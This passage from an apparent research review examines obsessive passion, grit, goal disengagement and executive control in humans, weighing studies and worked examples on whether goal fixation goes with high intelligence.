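Other work suggests that an active goal can make someone temporarily less capable at unrelated tasks, even if it helps with the goal itself. In *Unconscious goal activation and the hijacking of the executive function*, Marien, Custers and colleagues ran six experiments in which they activated a goal, such as socialising or academic success, without participants noticing. Participants then did worse on unrelated tasks that needed mental control, such as holding back an automatic response or spotting errors in a text. This effect is a change within one person over a few minutes, which is separate from differences in general intelligence between people.

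Shielding is normal and usually temporary. A firefighter who forgets dinner during a rescue will remember it later. Bélanger, Lafrenière and colleagues (2013), in *When Passion Makes the Heart Grow Colder*, linked shielding to the dualistic model. On their account, people with obsessive passion have a stronger tendency to suppress alternative goals because these goals compete with the activity, while people with harmonious passion have less need to do so because the activity already fits in with the rest of their lives.

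Suppression should also affect how people pursue a goal. Psychologists call a means *multifinal* if it serves several goals at once, such as running to work with a friend, which combines exercise, commuting and company. A means is *counterfinal* if it serves one goal at the expense of others, such as missing a sister's wedding to train for a marathon.

Bélanger, Schumpe and Nisa (2019), in *How passionate individuals regulate their activity with other life domains*, tested this prediction in four studies:

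1. In a survey, people with more harmonious passion preferred multifinal means, and people with more obsessive passion preferred counterfinal means.
2. The researchers repeated this result and found that the tendency to suppress other goals statistically accounted for the link between obsessive passion and counterfinal means.
3. They induced one type of passion or the other experimentally and found the same pattern.
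4. They manipulated the suppression of other goals directly, and this changed how people evaluated the means.

The fourth study manipulated suppression and showed that it can affect the preference for methods that harm other goals. A survey can't show that suppression comes before the preference, because people who already use such methods might learn to stop thinking about what they are losing.

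A simple calculation shows why it would. Suppose a musician has two ways to spend Saturday. Rehearsing with friends adds 6 units to her music and 4 to her friendships. Practising alone and missing a friend's wedding adds 9 units to her music and takes 5 from her friendships. She gives friendship a weight w, which is 1 when she has it fully in mind and 0 when she has suppressed it completely. The options are then worth

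rehearsing with friends = 6 + 4w

practising alone = 9 − 5w.

With w = 1, the rehearsal scores 10 and practising alone scores 4. With w = 0, practising alone scores 9 and the rehearsal scores 6. The scores are equal when w = 1/3, so the musician will miss the wedding once she has suppressed more than two thirds of the weight she normally gives to friendship. She can do this without being stupid or misjudging the benefits, because the choice is sensible for someone who cares only about music. She may regret it on Sunday, when w returns to 1.

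Kruglanski's account of extremism uses the same idea. Each need normally rules out some ways of satisfying the others. Someone who wants to lose weight also wants to eat and stay healthy, so they don't starve themselves. When one need dominates, which Kruglanski and colleagues called motivational imbalance in 2021, the others no longer constrain how the person satisfies it. The person then accepts actions they would once have rejected, and other people regard those actions as extreme because most people still have the usual constraints. The theory covers crash diets, dangerous sports, addiction and political violence.

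This theory separates exclusivity from rigidity more sharply than the passion questionnaire does. A person with one dominant goal has more methods to choose from, because fewer other considerations rule methods out. Such a person could be very flexible about means, switching from petitions to hunger strikes to sabotage as each one fails. Exclusivity and rigidity occur together in obsessive passion, but the mechanism does not require them to.

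Research by Vallerand's laboratory, the LRCS, on passion for political and environmental causes suggests that obsessive passion leads activists to use extreme tactics as well as effective, acceptable ones, and that the extreme tactics can harm the cause. Counterfinal means often have this problem. A person who has stopped caring about other people's goodwill for its own sake may think it irrelevant, but often still needs it to get what they want.

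In the meta-analysis by Curran and colleagues, people with obsessive passion concentrated less well on their activity than people with harmonious passion. The mechanism does not explain this, because shielding an activity from competing goals should make it easier to concentrate on. Perhaps the suppressed goals keep coming back, or perhaps worry about self-worth takes up the attention that shielding was supposed to free. The strong link with rumination suggests that obsessive people find it easier to leave other goals out of their plans than to stop thinking about the activity when they are meant to be doing something else.

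### What causes obsessive passion

Some of these correlations may reflect the causes of passion rather than its effects. Lalande, Vallerand and colleagues (2015) argue in *Obsessive Passion* that people can become obsessed because the rest of their life is unsatisfying. In four studies with 648 people, they measured how far participants felt free, competent and close to others, both in their favourite activity and outside it. For one study, they recruited hobby musicians through Facebook. Musicians who had these feelings more strongly when playing had more of both types of passion, but only obsessive passion was also higher in those who had little of these feelings at work.

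A musician with a dull job and few friends gives up less by playing all weekend. The musician's other goals were already going badly, so it would be wrong to say that the obsession had driven out rich competing goals. Low life satisfaction would then be a cause of exclusivity as well as a possible result of it.

Achievement might also produce obsession. A teenager who is praised for winning tournaments may come to feel worthless without that praise. Obsessive passion would then correlate positively with performance even if it did not improve the teenager's play. Survivorship bias could also make obsessive passion look more productive than it is, because most studies miss people who became obsessed, wore themselves out and quit.

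Few studies can distinguish between these possibilities. Of the 1,308 correlations that Curran and colleagues collected, only 26 came from studies that followed people over time. *Les Passions de l'Âme* describes one such study, in which 205 college football players answered questionnaires before and after a season. Players with more obsessive passion in August had more negative emotions in November, even when the analysis adjusted for their initial emotions. This makes it less likely that bad moods caused the obsession, although something else in the players' lives could have caused both.

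Experiments provide stronger evidence about causes. Curran and colleagues describe a method in which researchers randomly assign students to write about either a time when their favourite activity was in harmony with the rest of their life or a time when they had difficulty controlling the urge to do it. Students in the harmonious group then reported using better learning strategies. Ten minutes of writing can bring back a feeling, but it can't reproduce years of neglecting other things, so these experiments test a different kind of passion. Better reported strategies also don't necessarily mean better grades.

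In most studies, participants report their passion, hours and conflicts at one sitting, so a gloomy mood could affect every answer. Some of the questionnaire's items also overlap with the outcomes. Agreeing that an activity is "in harmony" with the rest of life is nearly the same as denying that it causes conflict, so a negative correlation between harmonious passion and conflict is to be expected. Vallerand and colleagues got the same results after removing four items that seemed to describe outcomes, but they kept the item about harmony. Measures of objective performance are less vulnerable to these problems because they come from records or other people's judgements.

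The 94 studies are also less independent than their number might suggest. Vallerand co-authored the review with Curran's team, he and his colleagues carried out about 46% of the research it covered, and every study in it used a version of his questionnaire. Enthusiasm for the theory would favour a clear advantage for harmonious passion, so it does not seem to explain the modest results for performance, at least.

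### The missing link with intelligence

All of this evidence concerns achievement, well-being and choice of means. No study appears to have given the same people both the passion questionnaire and a standard intelligence test, so it is not known whether more intelligent people are more or less prone to obsessive passion. This is the biggest gap in the research for the question of whether goal fixation accompanies high capability.

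The nearest studies measure abilities such as critical thinking rather than general intelligence. *The relationship between academic passions and critical thinking* grouped Chinese college students by how much of each type of passion they had for their studies. Students high on both types had the highest critical thinking scores, which is evidence against the idea that obsession simply makes people think less well. But critical thinking depends on education and effort as well as general intelligence, and these students may have had more practice at it.

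Research on celebrity fans suggests the opposite. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, compared people's attitudes to their favourite celebrity with their IQ. Following a celebrity for social reasons, such as the fun of talking about them with friends, had almost no relationship with IQ (r = −0.04). Intense personal attachment had a correlation of −0.29, and attitudes that the researchers class as pathological, −0.42. An earlier study of 102 people found similar correlations with spatial ability and critical thinking, but a later one with more than 1,700 adults found only a weak association.

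*The absorption-addiction model of celebrity worship* discusses this kind of devotion in terms of obsessive passion, since fans may feel an urge they can't control and neglect other parts of their lives. But the IQ results may reflect how interesting people find celebrities rather than how prone they are to obsession. Intelligent people might find celebrities less interesting and become equally obsessed with chess or mathematics. A fair test would have to let people name their own passion, as the passion questionnaire does.

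The data on performance can't fill the gap. Suppose that intelligence has a correlation of 0.30 with performance in some field, and obsessive passion has a correlation of 0.09. If a and b stand for these two correlations, the correlation between intelligence and obsessive passion must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

which works out at −0.92 to 0.98. Almost any relationship between intelligence and obsessive passion, from strongly negative to strongly positive, would fit.

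## Grit, persistence and knowing when to stop

Nobody appears to have given the same people both the passion questionnaire and an intelligence test, but many researchers have compared intelligence with grit. The psychologist Angela Duckworth defines grit as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, so it sounds more like goal fixation than almost any other trait psychologists measure. *Self-Control and Grit* (Duckworth and Gross, 2014) describes it as working towards one demanding goal for years or even decades, and distinguishes it from self-control, the ability to resist a passing temptation. A student who turns off the television to revise but changes her degree subject every year shows self-control but little grit.

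### What the grit scale measures

*Grit* (Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues, 2007) introduced a questionnaire with 12 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5 by how well each describes them. Six statements, including "I finish whatever I begin" and "I have achieved a goal that took years of work", measure perseverance of effort. The other six, including "My interests change from year to year" and "I often set a goal but later choose to pursue a different one", measure consistency of interests, and agreeing with them lowers the score.

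Consistency of interests is closer to duration, while perseverance of effort is mostly about intensity. Perseverance of effort also touches on rigidity, but only vaguely, because "Setbacks don't discourage me" is true both of someone who learns from a failure and tries another method and of someone who ignores it.

The grit scale doesn't measure whether a person has a single goal. Someone who has divided their free time between astronomy, chess and a choir for twenty years can get full marks for consistency, because their goals have lasted.

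### Students, cadets and spellers

Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues found that grit accounted for an average of 4% of the differences between people in various kinds of success, equivalent to a correlation of 0.20. Among 138 undergraduates at an Ivy League university, grittier students had higher grades (r = 0.25) but lower SAT scores (r = −0.20). When the researchers compared students with the same SAT scores, the correlation between grit and grades rose to 0.34.

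Admitting students on both test scores and school records would produce a negative link between grit and SAT scores like the one found at this university. The restricted range among admitted students also makes it hard to generalize to students overall.

The researchers also studied 175 finalists in the National Spelling Bee, an American contest for schoolchildren. Grittier finalists got further, partly because they had practised more. Grit was not clearly related to verbal IQ.

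The best-known results come from West Point, the US military academy, where new cadets go through a gruelling summer of training before courses begin. In two entering classes, with 1,218 and 1,308 cadets, grit predicted who would finish the summer. In the first class, it predicted this better than the academy's admissions score, which combines academic results, fitness and signs of leadership. The admissions score was better at predicting grades.

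A later paper stated that cadets with above-average grit were 99% more likely to finish than cadets with average grit. In an Iowa State University news release, the psychologist Marcus Credé called this "a really basic error" and put the true figure at about 3%. The mistake was to treat odds as probabilities. Suppose 95 out of 100 average cadets finish, so the odds of finishing are 19 to 1. Raising those odds by 99% makes them about 38 to 1, a probability of 97.4%, which is less than 3% higher than the original 95%.

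The cadet dropout rate nearly halves, though, from 5% to 2.6%, which might matter to an academy that wants to lose fewer cadets. The effect is still modest in a setting where almost everybody succeeds, and getting through a few weeks of physical and emotional strain is a narrow form of achievement.

In *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues (2019) studied West Point again, using ten years of data on 11,258 cadets. Cognitive ability was the best predictor of academic and military grades. Grit and physical ability were better predictors than cognitive ability of whether cadets finished the summer training and graduated within four years.

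Among the West Point cadets, cognitive ability correlated negatively with both grit and physical ability. West Point chooses cadets partly on academic ability and partly on fitness and leadership, so selection could produce both correlations even if neither exists in the general population. These data therefore give little support to the idea that intelligent people are less persistent, despite the very large sample.

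### Grit compared with intelligence

Duckworth's early public claims for grit went well beyond explaining 4% of the variance. *The Weak Case for Grit*, in Nautilus, quotes her telling the *New York Times* that her measure "beats the pants off I.Q." and SAT scores at predicting success in some situations. *Much Ado About Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) tested such claims by combining 88 samples totalling 66,807 people. The table shows the average correlations it found, corrected for the unreliability of the measures. Conscientiousness is the personality trait of being organised, dependable and hard-working.

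| | Grit overall | Perseverance of effort | Consistency of interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic performance | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

Overall grit had a correlation of only 0.05 with cognitive ability, which means the two shared a quarter of 1% of their variance. As far as the questionnaire captures intensity and duration, this matches what the correlation claim predicts for humans. However, many of the samples were students or other selected groups, so the figure for the whole population could be somewhat different. People may also rate themselves against those around them, so a medical student surrounded by hard workers might give herself a lower score than she would have at school.

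Grit correlates so strongly with conscientiousness (0.84) that Credé called it a relabelling of a trait psychologists had studied for over 50 years. Of grit's two facets, perseverance somewhat predicts academic performance even among equally conscientious people, but consistency of interests has very little connection with grades.

Grit adds little to predictions of achievement in studies of unselected groups. According to Medical Xpress (2016), researchers who tested 4,500 British twins found that personality predicted about 6% of the differences in their results in GCSEs, the national exams that English pupils take at 16. Grit predicted another 0.5%. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* reviews earlier studies with slightly more favourable results. Among schoolchildren in Finland and China, grit, and especially perseverance, predicted later achievement even after the researchers allowed for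 earlier achievement.

*In a Representative Sample Grit Has a Negligible Effect* (Zisman and Ganzach, 2020) used a survey that has followed a representative group of Americans since 1997. It measured how much of the variance in success each trait, including grit and intelligence, explained beyond the others. Intelligence explained 48 to 90 times as much of the variance as grit for success in education and 13 times as much for success in the job market.

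These ratios exaggerate the difference between intelligence and grit because they compare squared correlations. Taking the square root gives a fairer comparison. Intelligence was roughly seven to nine times as strongly linked to educational success as grit was, and three to four times as strongly linked to success at work. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* (Lechner, Danner and Rammstedt, 2019) found a similar gap at work in a representative sample of German adults, where grit's links with income and job prestige were about a third as strong as those of cognitive ability.

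In the German study, grit was better at predicting the effort people put into their jobs. It was more strongly linked than cognitive ability to working overtime, and about as strongly linked to the number of training courses people took. People who rate themselves as gritty apparently do work more, but the extra work explains only a small part of the differences in income and job prestige.

### The missing passion

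Duckworth has accepted some of this criticism. Asked about the meta-analysis in *MacArthur 'Genius' Angela Duckworth Responds To A New Critique Of Grit* (NPR, 2016), she agreed that grit belongs to the same family as conscientiousness but maintained that it has predictive power of its own. She has also said she is thinking about revising the questions about passion. She thinks passion matters at least as much as perseverance, and that being dogged about a goal that means nothing to you is "just drudgery".

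Jachimowicz, Wihler and colleagues (2018), in *Why grit requires perseverance and passion to positively predict performance*, argue that the scale leaves out passion. Consistency of interests is a poor substitute, since an academic may spend years revising papers on a subject they find unimportant. All the consistency items are also worded negatively, so the apparent difference between the facets may partly reflect how people respond to negative statements.

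Jachimowicz and colleagues first combined 127 studies with 45,485 participants and found an average association of 0.13 between grit scores and performance. The association was stronger in studies where most participants were likely to care about what they were doing, as entrepreneurs care about their own companies. Three people who did not know the hypothesis identified these studies, but they guessed at the participants' feelings from a description of the activity.

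They then surveyed 422 employees of a technology company and asked supervisors to rate their performance. The employees with the highest ratings tended to combine perseverance with as much passion for their work as they wanted. This combination explained 2% more of the variance in performance than the two measures separately. A study of 248 students found a similar pattern in grades, and suggested that students with both qualities did better partly because they became more immersed in their work.

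These results make it plausible that perseverance helps more when people care about the goal. They provide little evidence about the effect of sticking with a goal for a long time, though, because the new questions measure whether people feel as much passion as they would like to, and someone could feel that way about a job they started a few months ago. The low correlation between consistency of interests and grades remains the more direct evidence on whether keeping the same interests goes with achievement, but it comes largely from young people, who have not had time to keep a goal for decades.

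### A project with falling odds

Persistence is a virtue only up to a point, and the grit scale cannot measure where that point is. Duckworth and Gross expect gritty people to be flexible about their lower-level goals. For example, an aspiring novelist might abandon a hopeless manuscript and start a better one without giving up on becoming a novelist. But she would then agree less strongly with the statement "I finish whatever I begin", which would lower her grit score.

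A hypothetical example shows how someone could calculate when to stop. An inventor is developing a new battery. Each month of work costs $10,000, and success would pay $200,000. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the idea is workable. If it is, each month of work has a 20% chance of success; otherwise, she cannot succeed.

Let p be the probability that the idea is workable, given the failures so far. The next month of work brings in an average of

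0.2 × p × $200,000 = $40,000 × p

and costs $10,000, so it is worth doing as long as p is above 0.25.

Each failure lowers p. The odds that the idea is workable begin at 4 to 1. A workable idea fails in 80% of months and an unworkable one fails every time, so each failed month multiplies the odds by 0.8. After n failures,

odds = 4 × 0.8ⁿ and p = odds / (1 + odds).

After 11 failed months, p is 25.6%, and another month would bring in about $10,200 on average. After 12, p is 21.6% and another month would bring in only $8,600. The inventor should therefore stop after a year. The $120,000 she has spent by then doesn't affect the decision, because she can't get it back by continuing. She also has no reason to hold out for a better month, since p can only fall.

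The table shows her average profit if she decides in advance how many months of failure she will accept.

| Months before she gives up | Average profit |
|---|---|
| 3 | $53,000 |
| 6 | $77,000 |
| 12 | $88,000 |
| 24 | $71,000 |
| 36 | $48,000 |
| 60 | $0 |

Persistence pays well in this project, since giving up nine months too early costs her twice as much as carrying on for a year too long. But if the idea had only a 30% chance of being workable to begin with, she should stop after two months, with an average profit of about $2,000. Continuing for twelve months would lose her $42,000 on average. A person who gives every project a year would therefore make the best choice in the first case and a costly mistake in the second.

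Persistence and judgement can also fail separately. One inventor might correctly decide to continue for a year but give up in the third month. Another might have the stamina to continue for ten years but not know when to stop. The second inventor would score higher on a questionnaire about effort, although the first would make more money.

Being too optimistic at the start does limited harm. If the inventor wrongly believed that the first idea had a 95% chance of being workable, she would stop after 19 months and still make about $80,000 on average. The serious losses come from rigidly treating each failure as uninformative, because an inventor who does this never lowers p and so never stops.

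Her other goals also affect when she should stop. Suppose she could earn $5,000 a month, after costs, from another project. Each month on the battery then effectively costs her $15,000, so she should continue only while p is above 0.375, which means stopping after nine months. If she has put the other project out of her mind, as people with obsessive passion tend to do with competing goals, she will go on for twelve. She would look more rigid than someone who stopped at nine, but she would have read the evidence just as well. Exclusivity alone can make a person persist for longer, so researchers who see only the length of the effort can't distinguish it from rigidity.

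### Costly perseverance

Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California looked for the downsides of grit in three experiments, published in 2015. *Beyond Passion and Perseverance*, a review of grit research, reports that grittier people worked harder on problems that had no solution, and completed fewer problems as a result. They also put in more effort when they were losing a game. When given the chance to quit a game they were losing, they were more likely to stay, even though this could cost them money. USC Today reported the conclusion that people can find grit hard to switch off.

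Perseverance can lower a person's score on a timed test. Suppose that a 20-minute test contains equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable puzzles, and that each solvable one takes a minute. Someone who gives up on every unsolvable puzzle after a minute will get through 20 puzzles and solve 10. An equally able person who spends three minutes on each unsolvable puzzle will get through only 10 and solve 5.

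However, the participants did not know which problems were impossible. In most exams, a student who spends an extra minute on a hard question has some chance of solving it, but the researchers had removed that chance. The experiments show that gritty people lose more when effort is useless, but this doesn't mean they are worse off over a lifetime in which effort often works.

Larbi Alaoui and Christian Fons-Rosen (2021) addressed part of this objection by studying a game of luck, in which trying harder could not improve the odds. Grittier participants still tended to overplay and lose money. This is hard to explain as a sensible habit learned from solvable problems, unless the habit is so strong that people apply it without thinking. But a laboratory game has low stakes, and some participants may have kept playing because they enjoyed it.

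In experiments by Lucas and colleagues, grittier participants felt more positive about the task and had higher hopes of doing well, which helped to explain why they kept going when they were losing. In the battery example, this would mean that they had a higher p. They may have been willing to stop at the same point as everyone else, but didn't believe they had reached it.

Paul and Morton (2016), in a philosophical paper also called *Grit*, make beliefs like these central to perseverance. They focus on people who give up a goal they value as much as ever, rather than those who no longer value it, such as a doctoral student who decides that an academic career would not suit her. They argue that people often give up goals they still value because setbacks destroy their confidence that more effort will lead to success. Grit therefore partly consists of being slow to lose that confidence.

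Paul and Morton think that requiring more evidence before giving up can be rational, depending on a person's circumstances. A young writer whose first five stories are rejected has learned something about her chances, but perhaps not much if editors reject nearly everything. She could reasonably wait for more evidence before she gave up. The same resistance to bad news would ruin a roulette player. A fixed level of grit can thus be about right in one setting and much too high in another.

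### Letting go

In a separate line of research, Carsten Wrosch and colleagues (2003) developed a questionnaire about how people usually react when they must stop pursuing an important goal. Four statements, such as "It's easy for me to reduce my effort toward the goal", measure goal disengagement. Six others, such as "I seek other meaningful goals", measure goal re-engagement, which means finding other goals to pursue.

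In one study, the participants were parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. Caring for a seriously ill child can put a career or a planned move out of reach for years. Parents who found it easier to let go of such goals and take up new ones reported fewer symptoms of depression. The study measured goal adjustment and depression at the same time, so depression might also have made it harder for some parents to adjust their goals.

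The average effects are small. Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath (2020) combined 31 samples and found that quality of life correlated at 0.08 with disengagement and 0.19 with re-engagement. Riddell and colleagues (2025), drawing on more than 200 studies, also linked letting go of goals to less stress and depression, and taking up new ones to better functioning. People seem to benefit more from having something else to do than from being good at stopping. Similarly, the inventor with a second project loses less than others do by leaving the first.

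These findings count against the idea that people live best by holding on to one goal at any cost. Their bearing on capability is less clear, because unhappy people may still get a lot done. The questionnaire also covers goals that people already have to abandon, which leaves out the hard part, recognising that a goal is out of reach. It measures how easily people stop, not whether they stop at the right time, so someone who abandons every project after a few months without regret could get a perfect score for disengagement.

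## Intelligence, breadth of interest and mental flexibility

Questionnaires about letting go of goals do not show whether more intelligent people let go more readily, but two other kinds of research come closer. In one, psychologists have given personality questionnaires and intelligence tests to very large numbers of people. In the other, they have used laboratory tasks to measure how well people hold on to a goal, protect it from distraction and switch to another. Few of these researchers chose participants for their success, so selection effects are less of a concern than in studies of champions.

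### Personality and intelligence in large samples

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, each covering several narrower ones. The two most relevant to goal fixation are conscientiousness and openness (an interest in ideas, art and new experiences).

Of the Big Five personality traits, openness has the clearest link with intelligence. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 272 samples with 162,636 people, found an average correlation of 0.20. Intellectual interests and unconventional views were more strongly linked to intelligence than the other parts of openness. Orderly people scored slightly lower on intelligence tests.

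*Of Anchors & Sails* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) combines 1,325 studies. Its *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database* covers research from 1925 to 2013. The table gives some of the results for general intelligence from *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, an appendix to the book. Stanek and Ones corrected the correlations for unreliable measures. The range is their estimate of where the true correlation lies in 80% of settings.

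| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Range | Most relevant part of fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | Exclusivity |
| Openness overall | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.42 | Exclusivity |
| Curiosity | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.33 | Exclusivity |
| Variety seeking | 0.04 | −0.11 to 0.19 | Exclusivity |
| Industriousness | 0.32 | 0.23 to 0.42 | Intensity |
| Persistence | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.17 | Duration, rigidity |
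| Orderliness | −0.06 | −0.22 to 0.11 | Rigidity |
| Routine seeking | −0.13 | −0.28 to 0.02 | Rigidity |

Interest in ideas is one of the personality traits most strongly linked with intelligence. If you pick two people at random, the one with the higher IQ will also be more interested in ideas about 63% of the time. Part of this link may come from the questionnaires, because some ask whether people are quick to understand things, which is close to asking how intelligent they are.

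An interest in ideas is also limited evidence of broad goals, because a mathematician who thinks only about prime numbers could truthfully report a great love of ideas. Variety seeking is a closer measure of breadth, but its correlation with intelligence is almost zero. Intelligent people tend to enjoy thinking more than others do, but these results do not show that they divide their time among more pursuits. No trait in the table measures exclusivity directly, since none of the questionnaires includes questions about what people have given up.

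The figure for industriousness depends heavily on Project Talent, a survey of American high school students that began in 1960 and supplied about 92% of the participants. In a second appendix, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, the correlation falls from 0.32 to 0.13, with a range of −0.11 to 0.36. Project Talent was a representative sample, so there is no reason to dismiss it, but it covers only teenagers in one country at one time. The other 88 samples are more varied and suggest a much weaker link between intelligence and hard work, which could be negative in some settings.

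Other measures of drive give mixed results. Intelligence has a correlation of only 0.06 with ambition and 0.03 with a competitive, impatient "type A" personality. Its correlation with the drive to achieve in situations without much structure is 0.37, although this trait overlaps with openness as well as conscientiousness. Intelligence may therefore be more closely related to working independently than to wanting to win.

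The near-zero correlation for persistence matches the one for grit, and these questionnaires also fail to separate sensible persistence from the stubborn kind.

Rigidity mostly has small negative correlations with intelligence. People who like predictable days score a little lower on intelligence tests, and so do people who want matters settled and definite (−0.11). A correlation of −0.13 means that the more intelligent of two people is keener on routine about 46% of the time, so it is little help in predicting what an individual is like. Stanek and Ones also analysed "cold efficiency", a tendency to stick rigidly to principles whatever the consequences. This is closer to a fanatic's rigidity than a liking for routine is, but no study in their database had compared it with general intelligence. The most direct evidence on rigid principles is therefore mixed, with cold efficiency having a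 correlation of 0.14 with step-by-step reasoning in 25 samples and −0.17 with fluid ability in four small ones.

A liking for tidiness and order correlates much more negatively with fluid ability, at −0.32 across 50 samples. One explanation, which psychologists call the compensation hypothesis, is that people who find reasoning harder rely more on orderly habits. Many of the samples also came from universities, employers and armies, and the way these institutions select people could itself produce a negative correlation.

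For their meta-analysis, Stanek and Ones used only self-reports of personality, which may differ from how people behave. They left out children under 12 and people in clinical studies, so the data may miss many of those with the most extreme fixations. They also excluded laboratory tests of mental control, which measure flexibility through performance.

### Holding a goal, resisting distraction and switching

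Executive control is the set of mental processes that keep behaviour in line with a goal. Suppose a woman who normally drives straight home from work has promised to collect a prescription. She has to keep the errand in mind, resist the habit of turning left at the lights, and change her plan if the chemist has closed early. Psychologists have a task for each step:

1. **Holding a goal.** Pairs of characters flash up side by side, and the participant reads out the letters on the left and ignores any digits. Near the end, a plus sign means "read from the right from now on" and a minus sign means "read from the left". The participant has to keep this rule ready until the sign appears.
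2. **Resisting distraction.** A light flashes on one side of a screen, and a small arrow then appears briefly on the other side. People automatically look towards the flash, but to see which way the arrow points they have to look away from it.
3. **Switching.** A number and a letter appear together, such as 7G. If they are at the top of the screen, the participant decides whether the number is odd or even. If they are at the bottom, the participant decides whether the letter is a vowel or a consonant. People respond more slowly just after the rule changes, and the size of the delay shows how hard they find it to switch.

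These tasks involve goals that someone else has chosen and that last for seconds or minutes, so a person could excel at all three and still drop every hobby within a month.

### Goal neglect

In a 1996 study by the psychologist John Duncan and colleagues, some participants in the letter-reading task ignored the plus or minus sign and kept reading from the same side, even though they could still state the rule correctly when asked. Duncan called this goal neglect. It was common among people who scored well below average on a test of fluid reasoning and rare among those who scored above average.

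Someone who keeps reading from the left after a plus sign has failed to hold on to the instruction to change sides, which was part of the current goal, even though they look stuck on an old one. In this task, holding the goal firmly makes people more flexible.

Duncan and colleagues later investigated what makes people neglect a goal. People neglected part of a task more when they were given more complicated instructions, but not when another part was made faster or busier. Each extra rule seemed to make the others harder to follow. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues found that the ability to follow new rules correlated more strongly with fluid intelligence than several standard memory tests did, including tests of how many items a person can remember at once.

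Bhandari and Duncan revised this account in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*. When a task could be divided into separate parts, neglect depended more on how complicated each part was than on the total number of rules. Neglect also developed within the first few attempts and then stabilised, which suggests that people build a working plan of the task at the start and that some rules never properly become part of it. More intelligent people may be better at dividing a complicated goal into manageable pieces.

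Carroll and Bright (2016), in *Involvement of Spearman's g in conceptualisation versus execution of complex tasks*, describe a continuing controversy over why fluid intelligence and working memory correlate so strongly. People with higher fluid intelligence might be better at forming a clear idea of the task, at carrying it out under pressure, or at both.

Intelligence therefore probably helps people keep acting on a goal. But in these tasks, such as reading letters from a screen, the goal doesn't seriously compete with other things participants care about, such as friends or sleep. The results therefore concern how well people pursue a goal, and don't show whether they would give up other goals for it.

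### Stability and flexibility

Holding a goal and switching to another might draw on the same ability, or they might conflict. In 2000, Akira Miyake, Naomi Friedman and colleagues began to separate the two by giving 137 students nine tasks. Three tasks required resisting an automatic response, three required switching between rules, and three required updating memory, for example by keeping track of the latest animal and the latest metal in a long list of words. Students who did well at one kind of task tended to do well at the others, but the correlations were far from perfect.

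In later work, Friedman and Miyake instead divided the differences between people into a common factor that contributed to all the tasks and separate factors that contributed only to switching or only to updating. Once they had allowed for the common factor, they found no separate factor for resisting automatic responses. They interpret the common factor as the ability to keep a goal active and use it to guide behaviour, which would explain why every task requires this ability. The switching factor may reflect how quickly a person can clear away an old goal to make room for a new one.

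Intelligence is more closely related to some parts of executive control than to others. In a 2006 study of 234 young adults by Friedman, Miyake and colleagues, people with higher intelligence scores were much better at updating the contents of working memory. After the researchers allowed for the overlap between the abilities, intelligence had only small, statistically non-significant links with switching between tasks and resisting automatic responses. So people who are good at reasoning are not necessarily quick to switch.

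A study of about 950 twins provides some of the best evidence that stability and flexibility can conflict. When the twins were between 14 and 36 months old, researchers showed them an attractive toy and told them not to touch it for 30 seconds. Friedman, Miyake and colleagues reported in 2011 that, at 17, those who had been quicker to touch the toy were worse at keeping to a goal (the common factor) but better at the part of switching that the common factor does not cover (the switching factor). They also had lower IQs, and the differences in executive control accounted for this.

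A simple model shows why there might be a tradeoff and how a person could escape it. Suppose a student is working while things of varying strength compete for her attention. Distractions have an average strength of 1, and good reasons to change what she is doing have an average of 3. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She changes course whenever something's strength is above her threshold.

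| Person | Threshold | Distractions that succeed | Good reasons missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| The student | 2 | 16% | 16% |
| The student | 3 | 2% | 50% |
| Her friend | 3 | 2% | 2% |

Raising her threshold makes the student harder to distract, but she also misses more good reasons to change. Her friend is better at telling good reasons from distractions, so good reasons have an average strength of 5 for him. With the same high threshold, he ignores nearly every distraction and still changes course when he should.

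In this model, when both people have a threshold of 3, they are equally able to hold a goal, but only the student is often unable to let it go. An observer could not tell them apart during an afternoon of distractions, and would see a difference only when the evidence favoured a change. Researchers therefore cannot detect rigidity by measuring concentration and perseverance unless they also give people a good reason to stop.

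Findings on goal neglect fit the friend's advantage, since people with higher fluid intelligence stay on task and still respond to a cue to change. The twins' results look more like a difference in threshold, meaning how strong a reason must be before someone changes course. Both could be true, because people could differ in this threshold and in how well they recognise good reasons.

Experiments give some support to the idea of a threshold that shifts with circumstances. Dreisbach and Goschke (2004) asked people to respond to characters in one colour and ignore those in another, and then changed the colours. Participants who had just seen pleasant pictures were less likely to stay stuck on the old colour, but a new colour distracted them more easily. The brief change in mood seemed to make their attention more flexible but less stable.

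The trade-off between stability and flexibility may be avoidable, however. In *No Need to Choose* (2022), Geddert and Egner varied how often people had to switch tasks and how often distracting information got in the way. When switches were frequent, people became readier to switch but not more distractible, so they could adjust the two separately. The trade-off therefore seems to arise in some conditions rather than being a fixed limit on the mind, and highly capable people need not be either distractible or inflexible.

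### When a familiar answer hides a better one

People can also become stuck on a method while their goal stays the same. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In one, the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jug, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units.

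Participants solved five puzzles that all needed this method, then received some that had a shortcut. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3, for instance, the long method gives 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 = 20 is much simpler. More than 80% of people missed the shortcut. When Luchins gave them a puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done the practice puzzles. This is the Einstellung effect (from a German word for a mental set or attitude), in which a method that worked before stops people from finding a better one.

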